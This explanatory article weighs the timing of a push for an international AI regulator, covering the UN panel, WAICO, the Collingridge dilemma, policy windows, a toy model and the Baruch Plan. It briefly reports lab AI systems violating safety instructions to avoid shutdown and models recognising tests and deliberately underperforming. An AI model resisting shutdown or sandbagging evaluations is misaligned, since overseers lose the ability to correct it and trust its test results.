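# Whether and When to Push for an International AI Regulatory Body

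## What would an international AI regulator do, and what exists today?

An international AI regulator would be a body that several states create and empower to set binding rules for artificial intelligence, check that states and companies follow them, or impose consequences on those that do not. No worldwide body of this kind exists. Since 2018, researchers, company executives and the UN Secretary-General have proposed one. Many modeled their proposals on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not build them. Some supporters want to campaign for a regulator now, while others think that research, drafting and diplomacy should come first.

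Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few companies can build these systems, largely because training them takes so much computing power (compute).

### What a regulator would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) divides the jobs that international bodies could do for AI into two groups. The first is scientific and practical work, namely safety research, building expert consensus, developing AI systems and spreading access to them. The second is rulemaking and enforcement, which consists of setting safety standards, helping states and developers apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models.

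To see how the regulatory jobs fit together, suppose states agree that no developer may release a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute until it has passed a safety test.

1. Someone has to set the rule, which means fixing the compute threshold and the test, and revising both as the technology changes.
2. Someone has to monitor, that is, collect information on who owns large numbers of chips and who is training large models.
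3. Someone has to verify. Verification means checking that a state or company keeps its commitment without relying on its word, for instance by examining a data centre's records or by repeating the safety test on the finished model.
4. Someone has to enforce the rule by attaching a cost to a breach, such as a fine, a refused licence, or the loss of access to chips or markets.

One body need not do all of this. In May 2023, senior leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a strong international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. That September, TIME reported on this proposal and on a lighter one from a white paper that Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote. The paper's International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to their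 national regulators. Governments would enforce the scheme by closing their markets to companies from uncertified jurisdictions and restricting chip exports to those jurisdictions. Trager argued that powerful states are more likely to accept a less intrusive scheme.

Both designs count as regulators because each imposes a duty that a state or developer cannot simply ignore. Two practical tests for any existing body are therefore whether it can inspect an unwilling developer and whether it can bind a state.

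Many proposed AI bodies would fail both tests by design. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The table matches each model with an existing organisation of that type and the closest of the four bodies that Ho and colleagues outlined.

| Model | What such a body does | Existing example | Closest body in Ho and colleagues |
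|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Assesses the evidence without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Hosts talks and agrees informal norms | G7 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Brings national rules into line through common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
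| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Checks compliance and responds to breaches | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if states let it monitor compliance |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Watches for crises and helps to contain them | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | Pools scientists, money and equipment | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
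| Distribution of benefits or access | Brings a technology to people who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Only the enforcement model is always a regulator, though a coordinating body becomes one if its standards are binding. The other models can do useful work without power over anyone. So can a network of national institutes that share methods for testing AI systems, an arrangement somewhere between joint research and coordination.

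One type of body can still develop into another. Maas and Villalobos note that a forum for political consensus can prepare negotiations on a stricter regime, and can set informal norms if those negotiations stall. Ho and colleagues were confident that safe development needs international standards, but listed compliance monitoring and control of inputs only as a "maybe" for that purpose. They also expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, although they thought the major powers might share an interest in safety.

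### Why national rules may not be enough

The simplest argument for an international body is that the harm crosses borders. A model that helps someone design a toxic chemical or a cyberweapon can do damage far from the country where a company trained it. Ho and colleagues conclude that a country's regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home, because people there can access foreign systems and be harmed by accidents and misuse abroad.

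Competition between states adds to the problem, because a government that expects its rivals to regulate their developers lightly has a reason to do the same, even if all of them would prefer strict rules for everybody. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and they expected that pressure to grow as AI advances. An agreement with monitoring is meant to remove this reason for leniency by letting each government see what the others are doing.

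Developers that face costly rules in one country might also train their models in a laxer one and sell access over the internet. This is less of a worry while the hardware is in so few places. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a UN scientific panel put about three quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers in the United States and roughly 15% in China, so a developer that leaves both countries has few places to go. That could change, because Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which brings capabilities that only a few can afford today within reach of many more.

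The same concentration also supports a case against a new body. If two governments have jurisdiction over about 90% of the relevant compute, a deal between Washington and Beijing could cover most frontier development without a new organisation, and an organisation without both of them would fail at much of its purpose. Maas and Villalobos note that national rules can also reach beyond borders, through export controls on chips and the "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide adapt to European Union rules to keep selling there. They count five broad approaches to international AI governance, three of which involve no new institution: relying on national measures like these, applying existing international law, and adapting existing organisations. They add that recent trends in world politics have pushed states towards extending what they already have. Aki Enkenberg of Finland's foreign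 ministry similarly told TIME in 2023 that existing UN bodies could do a lot of the work, and that someone should have looked for gaps before proposing an agency.

Existing AI governance does seem to have gaps. In its preliminary report, the UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, which it found fragmented and rarely tested. According to Business Standard's account of the report, there is no common mechanism for managing AI risks and no shared standard for evaluating AI systems. The account also says that the companies building frontier systems largely design the safety evaluations, so governments depend on what those companies choose to disclose. This is good evidence that common standards and outside testing are needed, but it does not establish that only a new international regulator could supply them.

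### What exists in late 2026

The four international bodies that come up most often in this debate are a UN scientific panel, a UN forum, a network of government testing institutes, and a new organisation based in Shanghai. The two UN bodies and the network cannot inspect developers or impose binding rules on states. No such power appears in public descriptions of the Shanghai organisation either, though there is less evidence about it.

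The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established both UN bodies and limited their work to non-military AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one nationality or affiliation. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Their job is to synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where they see a need. This is close to the IPCC model. The resolution gives the panel no right to demand documents from a company, test a model or visit a laboratory.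 The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 called for stronger independent evaluation, but the panel cannot carry out any itself.

The **Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance** is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next session will be in New York in 2027. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and help for countries with little AI capacity. The two co-chairs write a non-binding summary at the end of each session.

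The resolution includes one step towards agreement between governments. The co-chairs of the Dialogue's 2027 session are to hold consultations on "common understandings on priority areas", as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly may also decide at that review, during its session that opens in September 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Both depend on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions for staff.

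The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that study and test advanced AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. The institutes compare evaluation methods and run joint testing exercises. The network has no treaty basis and no authority over developers, so a member can compel a company to act only if its own law allows it.

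China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's three priorities are building AI capacity, especially in developing countries; matching the supply of AI technology with demand; and supporting the UN's work. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its aim is the orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

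None of these tasks involves inspection, and SESEC lists respect for national sovereignty among the organisation's principles. SESEC's summary of the agreement does not make clear whether any of the Council's decisions bind members. Russia's membership is a hint that they do not. In July 2023 its representative told the UN Security Council that Russia opposed supranational oversight bodies for AI, yet Russia became a founding member of WAICO, so it presumably does not regard WAICO as one.

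WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to ratify and that 38 countries were founding members, and he spoke of China as still helping to set up the organisation (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement (Tatar-inform, *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*).

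WAICO's membership limits what it could do about frontier AI, even if its members later gave it stronger powers. SESEC's August 2026 list of 37 members includes China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no EU state and not the United States, which has most of the compute according to the panel's figures. SESEC also observes that most members have limited technological capabilities. WAICO could still influence how those countries adopt AI and whose standards they use.

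The European Union is a partial exception. Its AI Act binds 27 member states and the companies that sell in their market, and the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. This meets the literal definition of a regulator created by several states, but it is regional, and the states where companies build most frontier models have no part in making its rules. People who call for an international AI regulator usually mean one that would also have authority over the United States and China.

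### Proposals since 2018

The idea of a global agency is older than ChatGPT, and its fortunes have gone up and down.

- In 2018 two academics, Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, proposed an international AI organisation that would begin as an informal forum and could take on more authority later. In the same year France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on the IPCC model. Maas and Villalobos describe that plan as the precursor of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for policy cooperation.
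- In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders argued that the world might eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The comparison gave the idea a wide audience. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.
- In September 2023 his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told TIME that the UN's Summit of the Future, a year later, "would be the right moment for this agency to be created". A UN advisory body was to study the options first, and in 2024 it stopped short of recommending an agency. The summit decided on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue instead.
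- In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory testing and independent audits of frontier models before release, and for governments to have the power to block unsafe ones. Business Standard compared his essay with the UN panel's preliminary report, which recommended standardised assessment by third parties.
- In July 2026 Guterres spoke at the launch of WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

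These calls differ too much to count as support for a single institution. OpenAI's leaders wrote about an authority with inspectors, for systems that did not yet exist. Amodei proposes powers that governments would hold, while the panel proposes common methods and outside assessors. Guterres asked for every nation to have a say, which a forum could provide.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about an international AI regulator often run together four questions that can have different answers.

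1. Is a body needed? This depends on whether the risks call for common rules and checks, and on whether national law, existing organisations or a deal between a few states could provide them.
2. When should it exist? A body could be necessary for systems that developers will build in some years' time and have little to do before then. OpenAI's proposal was of this kind, since it applied only above a certain level of capability or compute.
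3. When should people push for it? A push means public or diplomatic advocacy for creating a regulator, which is a different act from creating one. Negotiations take time, so someone who wants a working body in five years may have to start campaigning well before that. Someone else may want it just as soon and still expect an early campaign to fail, or to produce a bad treaty.
4. What should happen in the meantime? Governments and researchers can do groundwork, such as developing verification methods, training staff, drafting texts and agreeing standards, whether or not anybody is campaigning for a regulator.

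Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that a substantial agreement between states might have to wait for a serious AI incident to create the political will. He also thought it could be prudent to set up, before then, a body that required very little of its members and could serve as a foundation later. The distinction matters because views like his can't be classed as simply for or against an international body.

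## Why does it matter when the push is made?

Drexel's advice to begin with an undemanding body assumes that governments will not accept much until they have seen harm, and will then need something ready. Research on how societies control new technologies helps us judge whether it is safe to wait for harm, while research on how governments change policy helps us judge what has to be ready, and when.

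### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People have to know that the technology has these effects, or will have them, and they have to be able to change it. He argued that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time:

- While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its social effects to justify controlling it.
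- By the time the effects are plain, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes the first half of Collingridge's shortest statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today we can easily measure the harm, but the car is very hard to change.

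*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects are hard to know early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their lives. Technologies become hard to change later mainly because they come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe other causes that he identified. Competition between firms or states narrows the range of options that anyone considers. Experts and organisations with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Projects that need a lot of capital, specialised infrastructure and years of construction are slow to correct after a mistake.

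Collingridge thought that attempts at better prediction would fail, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. He also advised keeping several technical options open, though he admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

Croy argues that this advice to seek flexibility gives no way of deciding how much to seek. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring and correcting it either. He adds that foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of the electric car, which was new then, much better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. In his view, the dilemma depends on how much people know at a given time, and the practical task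 is to find out how far their predictions can be trusted.

### How well the dilemma fits AI

In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a set of talk slides, Maas (2024) applies the dilemma to AI governance, describing an "information problem" followed by a "power problem". Applied to an international regulator, the argument has three steps.

1. States that act early cannot predict, or agree on, what the technology will do. They would have to choose a compute threshold and a safety test before knowing which capabilities are dangerous. Even a good threshold would age as the compute needed for a given capability falls.
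2. While they wait for better information, use of the technology spreads. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contrasts the World Wide Web, which needed about 15 years to reach a billion users, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million in two months. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week.
3. Control then becomes harder. Maas gives three reasons: people have built the technology into their work in ways that are difficult to reverse, some companies and states have a clear interest in keeping things as they are, and governance has settled on particular ways of framing the problem.

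Some models reach the third step on the day of release. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, other people can download the model and retrain it for malicious purposes. The UN panel rates the developer's remaining ability to prevent misuse as "almost none". A regulator that opened a year later could restrict the next model but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

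In other respects, AI fits the dilemma less neatly. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". AI is at both stages, since it is late to shape how people use chatbots but still early to shape the more autonomous systems that developers have yet to build. People campaigning for an international regulator therefore have to specify which systems they mean. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority for future systems, which put them on the early side of the dilemma, where the main risk is writing rules for the wrong thing.

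Croy's point about degrees of foresight also applies. Researchers can test today's models for early signs of behaviour that would be dangerous in stronger ones, whereas nobody in 1908 could experiment on the traffic of 1960. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. This evidence is much better than a guess, but it is weaker than a record of real accidents because laboratory behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

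Late control may also be more feasible for frontier AI than it was for cars, because so few companies supply what developers need. According to the panel, a single provider holds at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain, including designing AI chips, producing them and making the lithography machines used to produce them. As long as this concentration lasts, governments that control access to these suppliers could still slow or stop frontier training after its risks became obvious. Restricting access would do less about models already in circulation, and the concentration gives a few rich companies a strong reason to oppose controls.

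The dilemma applies to a regulator as well as to the technology. States that create one early know little about how it will perform, and they may find it hard to change later. Maas warns that the initial structure of an international regime may be critical to its success because states cannot always amend it easily. Lock-in occurs when a rule or institution outlasts the reasons for it. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions therefore applies to treaties too. The less states know when they sign, the more they should value a text they can revise.

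### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel describes a closely related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but it lags behind the technology, and by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late to make them".

Collingridge was mainly concerned with effects that nobody can observe yet. Much of the panel's concern is with facts that somebody could establish today but that governments, which depend on what developers disclose, cannot see. The tests themselves can also mislead:

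- Tests wear out. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once models score almost perfectly, a test cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one.
- A model may have memorised the published answers to a test during training, so that its score exaggerates what it can do.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it can, either on its own account or because somebody instructed it to.

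These obstacles matter for any treaty that relies on a safety test. If states took years to agree on a test, then by the time the treaty came into force, developers might already have models that pass it easily or recognise it.

The panel nevertheless calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests in which a model carries out tasks in a changing environment, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continued monitoring after release. Each could shorten the delay between a new capability and good evidence about it. None requires an international regulator, although some require developers to give outsiders deeper access than they do now.

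People can use the evidence dilemma to argue for opposite policies. At the report's release, Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act together without delay (United Nations press statement, 2026). Someone else could accept every finding in the report and conclude that governments should first fund better evidence. The panel, which may not prescribe policy, does not choose between these positions. Its report more directly supports improving measurement urgently than creating a new regulator urgently.

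### Policy windows

Even with good evidence, governments act on a problem only at certain times. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda of the United States government. He described three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that needs action.
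- In the policy stream, specialists develop and refine possible solutions.
- The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, lobbying and shifts in public mood.

Major change becomes possible during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which attention, a workable proposal and political will coincide. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis or accident can open a window from outside, and "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and effort in promoting a proposal, can open one from within.

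Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that specialists may have to produce a solution before policymakers pay attention to the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can work out the options from scratch. They add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them.

A serious incident would not be enough to produce an effective AI regulator without earlier preparation. Suppose an AI system helped cause a disaster and the major powers agreed within weeks that they had to act. If nobody had worked out how inspectors could verify the size of a training run without exposing trade secrets, negotiators would have to choose between a vague declaration and a hurried text. Preparing in advance is valuable because the work would take longer than the few months that the political will to act might last.

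Some windows are easier to foresee than disasters. An activists' guide from the Commons Library lists changes in government and national mood among the things that open windows, and notes that windows sometimes open predictably. The coming review of the Global Digital Compact is a scheduled opportunity. Scheduled meetings draw attention and provide a place to negotiate, but they can't create political will.

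Kingdon studied one government, but an international AI regulator with authority over frontier developers needs at least the US and Chinese governments to be willing at the same time. A policy window in one country may close before one opens in the other. This makes usable windows rarer, so it matters more to be ready for one.

The account leaves open whether advocates should campaign between windows. If windows come mostly from outside events, a campaign launched at the wrong moment will probably achieve little. But if policy entrepreneurs can help open them, somebody has to campaign before conditions look favourable. Maas gives historical examples of pushing too early and of missing a chance. International lawyers debated a "Center of the Earth Treaty" in the 1950s and a global regime for weather control in the 1960s and 1970s, well ahead of any need. As an example of a missed chance, the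 American diplomat George Kennan proposed an international environmental agency in 1970, and environmental law remains fragmented today. This example is suggestive at most, since nobody knows whether a stronger campaign would have produced an agency or whether the agency would have worked.

### Lead time

A body also has a lead time, which runs from the day states agree to create it to the day it can do its job. Amodei had this kind of delay in mind when he wrote, according to Business Standard, of having to activate a "slow and rickety policy apparatus".

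Lead times depend heavily on what a body requires of its members. The UN's scientific panel, which has no power over anyone, published its preliminary report ten months after the General Assembly created it. Binding rules take longer. According to Maas, the seabed mining provisions of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took from 1968 to 1982, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not gain significantly stronger verification powers until 1997.

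AI capabilities change over months. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If states took only three years to negotiate, ratify and staff an AI regulator, and the trend continued, the length of those tasks would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and about 500-fold at the faster one. Systems that could do a day of a programmer's work when the talks began could do about seven weeks of it when the regulator opened at the slower rate, or about two years of it at the faster one.

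The trend may not last for three years, it covers only some kinds of software work, and a system that can complete longer tasks is not proportionally more dangerous. But the comparison shows that negotiators would be writing rules for systems quite unlike the ones they could examine.

Long lead times are a reason to start early. If a regulator has to be working by 2032, takes four years to set up, and can be agreed on only after two years of campaigning, the campaign has to begin in 2026. But the speed of AI progress is a reason not to settle technical details at the start, because a threshold chosen in 2026 could be useless by 2032.

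### A small model of the choice

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. The model is this reference's own and all of its numbers are invented, so the results help show which assumptions matter but are not forecasts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a push now yields an effective body | 0.05 |
| p | Chance that a later push does, before adjusting for damage or groundwork | 0.30 |
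| d | Amount by which a failed push now lowers p | 0.10 |
| g | Amount by which groundwork raises p | 0.10 |
| s | Chance that there is still time for a later push | 0.80 |

Advocates who push now succeed at once with probability q. If they fail, they may get a second attempt, but only if there is still time, and the earlier failure will have reduced their chances. Their overall probability of getting an effective body is

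q + (1 − q) × s × (p − d) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.202.

Advocates who prepare first give up the early attempt. They succeed if there is still time and the later push works, with better odds because of the groundwork:

s × (p + g) = 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32.

With these numbers, preparing first leads to an effective body 32% of the time, and pushing now does so about 20% of the time. Pushing now adds 3.4 percentage points because the early attempt sometimes succeeds where the later one would have failed. But the damage from failure lowers the chance by 7.6 points, and the missing groundwork lowers it by another 7.6.

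The result depends strongly on s, the chance of a later opportunity. The two strategies are equally good when s is about 0.24. Someone who thinks s is lower than that should push now despite the poor odds, because waiting would probably mean never trying. If s stays at 0.8, pushing now is better only if q is above about 0.19, nearly four times the value in the table.

A later push is in time only if a policy window opens and the body can start work before the systems it is meant to control arrive. People who expect very dangerous AI within a few years should therefore choose a low value for s. They should usually lower q as well, because a body agreed now would also need time to become effective. If s were 0.2 and q only 0.02, pushing now would succeed about 6% of the time and preparing first 8%. Short timelines favour an immediate push only if a body created now could be ready in time.

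Some of the model's simplifications favour pushing now, and others favour waiting. The model assumes that an effective body is equally valuable whenever it arrives, although one that started earlier would provide more years of protection. It also assumes that groundwork takes no time, although a long programme of preparation could itself reduce s. It leaves out what people who push now could learn from failure and, except through g, what people who wait could learn about AI in the meantime.

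### Pushing and preparing at the same time

The calculation so far compares pushing without preparation and preparation without a push. Advocates could do both. Suppose that a failed push does no damage and takes nothing away from the groundwork. The probability of an effective body is then

q + (1 − q) × s × (p + g) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.354.

This is better than the 0.32 from preparing alone. The advantage equals q × (1 − s × (p + g)), which is positive whenever the early push has any chance of success and the later one is not certain to succeed. Under these conditions, the early push adds another attempt without lowering the later one's chance of success.

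Low odds are therefore not a sufficient reason to wait. The case for waiting needs at least one of three further claims.

**A failed push can make later attempts harder.** Governments that have publicly rejected a proposal may be reluctant to reconsider it, and opponents who organised to defeat it may stay organised. If this damage, d, is 0.10, the chance of success for advocates who both push early and prepare falls to 0.278, which is worse than preparing alone. When the early push has only a 5% chance of success and the other numbers are unchanged, preparing alone becomes the better choice once d exceeds about 0.045.

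**A push could take effort away from groundwork** if the same experts, diplomats and donors have to do both. In this example, if the push does no other damage, waiting is better when it removes more than about 45% of the benefit of groundwork. How likely that is depends on who does the work. The UN panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, so a negotiation could easily occupy the few officials who might otherwise develop tests. A public campaign by people who would not have done technical work would take much less away from groundwork.

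**The push creates a bad body.** The formula allows only for an effective body or none at all, but states might create one that is too weak to enforce its rules, serves the largest companies, or concentrates on the wrong risks. Governments could then treat the problem as solved, and lock-in would make the body hard to replace. Suppose such a body is worth nothing and rules out a later attempt. If the alternative to waiting is to push both now and later, and the early push does no other damage, waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of a bad body exceeds about 11%, roughly twice the assumed chance of an effective one. If the bad body also did harm, for instance by giving legal approval to unsafe systems, a smaller chance would be enough to favor waiting.

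## What does the history of other international bodies show about timing?

The choice between pushing and preparing depends partly on how much a failed push damages the next attempt and whether a body that starts weak can become strong. History can help answer both questions. Supporters of an AI regulator compare AI most often with nuclear energy, which also has the longest record on both. Agreements on battleships, the seabed, weather control, the ozone layer and Iran's nuclear programme help show which parts of that record are specific to nuclear energy.

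### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, ten months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States was still the only country that had such bombs. It offered to give them up in stages if a UN agency took control of the dangerous parts of nuclear energy everywhere. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

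*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea of international control of nuclear weapons to 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In March 1946, a State Department committee finished a detailed scheme, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written mostly by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

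The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own all the raw material for bombs, run its own reactors, research peaceful and military uses, and license ordinary power plants. It would spread its facilities across several countries so no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

Baruch kept the outline of the committee's plan but made its terms stricter. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violations, which no Security Council member could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and remained free to make more.

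Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, the Soviet Union argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce other countries.

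The United States and the Soviet Union were each asking the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

In December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the approval had no effect. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, about five years after Bush and Conant's warning and much sooner than most American officials had expected.

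### Did the failure delay nuclear control?

In talk slides, Maas says that the failure of the Baruch Plan led to "decades of delay" in effective control of nuclear weapons. This is true only if some plan had a real chance in the late 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any did, and call the failure "overdetermined" because many causes worked against agreement at once.

Soviet evidence suggests that Stalin was unlikely to accept the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. He launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway finds from Stalin's cables that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully, but he warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Andrei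 Gromyko, who had represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

American support was shallow too. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a smaller army, and they expected the monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Goodwill might not have solved the problem of inspection either, because inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme.

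Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have been enough to produce an agreement. The changes they think might have produced one are remote, such as Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the two powers, or leaders who worried far more about the long term. They had fewer histories of the Soviet side to draw on than of the American side. They also stress that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result, so they advise readers to learn more from how people reasoned and reacted than from the outcome.

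"Delay" is a misleading word for what followed, because the system that states eventually accepted was different from the one first proposed. The American plan was meant to leave no country with nuclear weapons of its own. Under the later system, five countries keep theirs and the others promise not to build any. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Soviet test of 1949 ended the chance for a central authority, but it is doubtful that this chance ever existed.

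The attempt itself did some damage. Baruch told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he left himself little room to compromise on it. Critics at the time pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission.

Expertise was also scarce. In the same months, Congress was deciding whether civilians or soldiers should run the American nuclear programme. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that scientists put far more energy into that fight than into analysing the plans for international control. That campaign was domestic, but people who want to prepare first worry that campaigning for an international AI body would take effort away from groundwork in the same way.

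A treaty signed in 1946 would also have contained a technical mistake. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied on "denatured" fuel, which states could use in power plants but supposedly not in bombs. Experts at the time believed this was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe say it is not. The plan's consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous would need constant reconsideration, so a treaty that fixed the line without a way to move it would have fallen short of their advice.

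### The IAEA and its slow growth

In December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower proposed something less ambitious, an agency that would hold a bank of nuclear material. The United States, the Soviet Union and others would stock the bank, and any country could draw on it for peaceful purposes. The bank would gradually reduce the material available for weapons. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Eisenhower wanted to avoid the fate of Baruch's plan. He presented it as an advantage that governments could start without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system.

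The failure of 1946 did not prevent a second attempt, but it did make that attempt more modest. It is hard to conclude more than that, because much else had changed by then. Stalin had died in March 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and nuclear knowledge was spreading regardless of what the United States wanted.

States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and the agency opened on 29 July 1957, according to EBSCO's *International Atomic Energy Agency Begins Operations*. VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace*, an account of a talk at a Vienna disarmament centre, points out that the founding coincided with the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian Revolution. Good relations between the great powers therefore can't explain the agency's founding.

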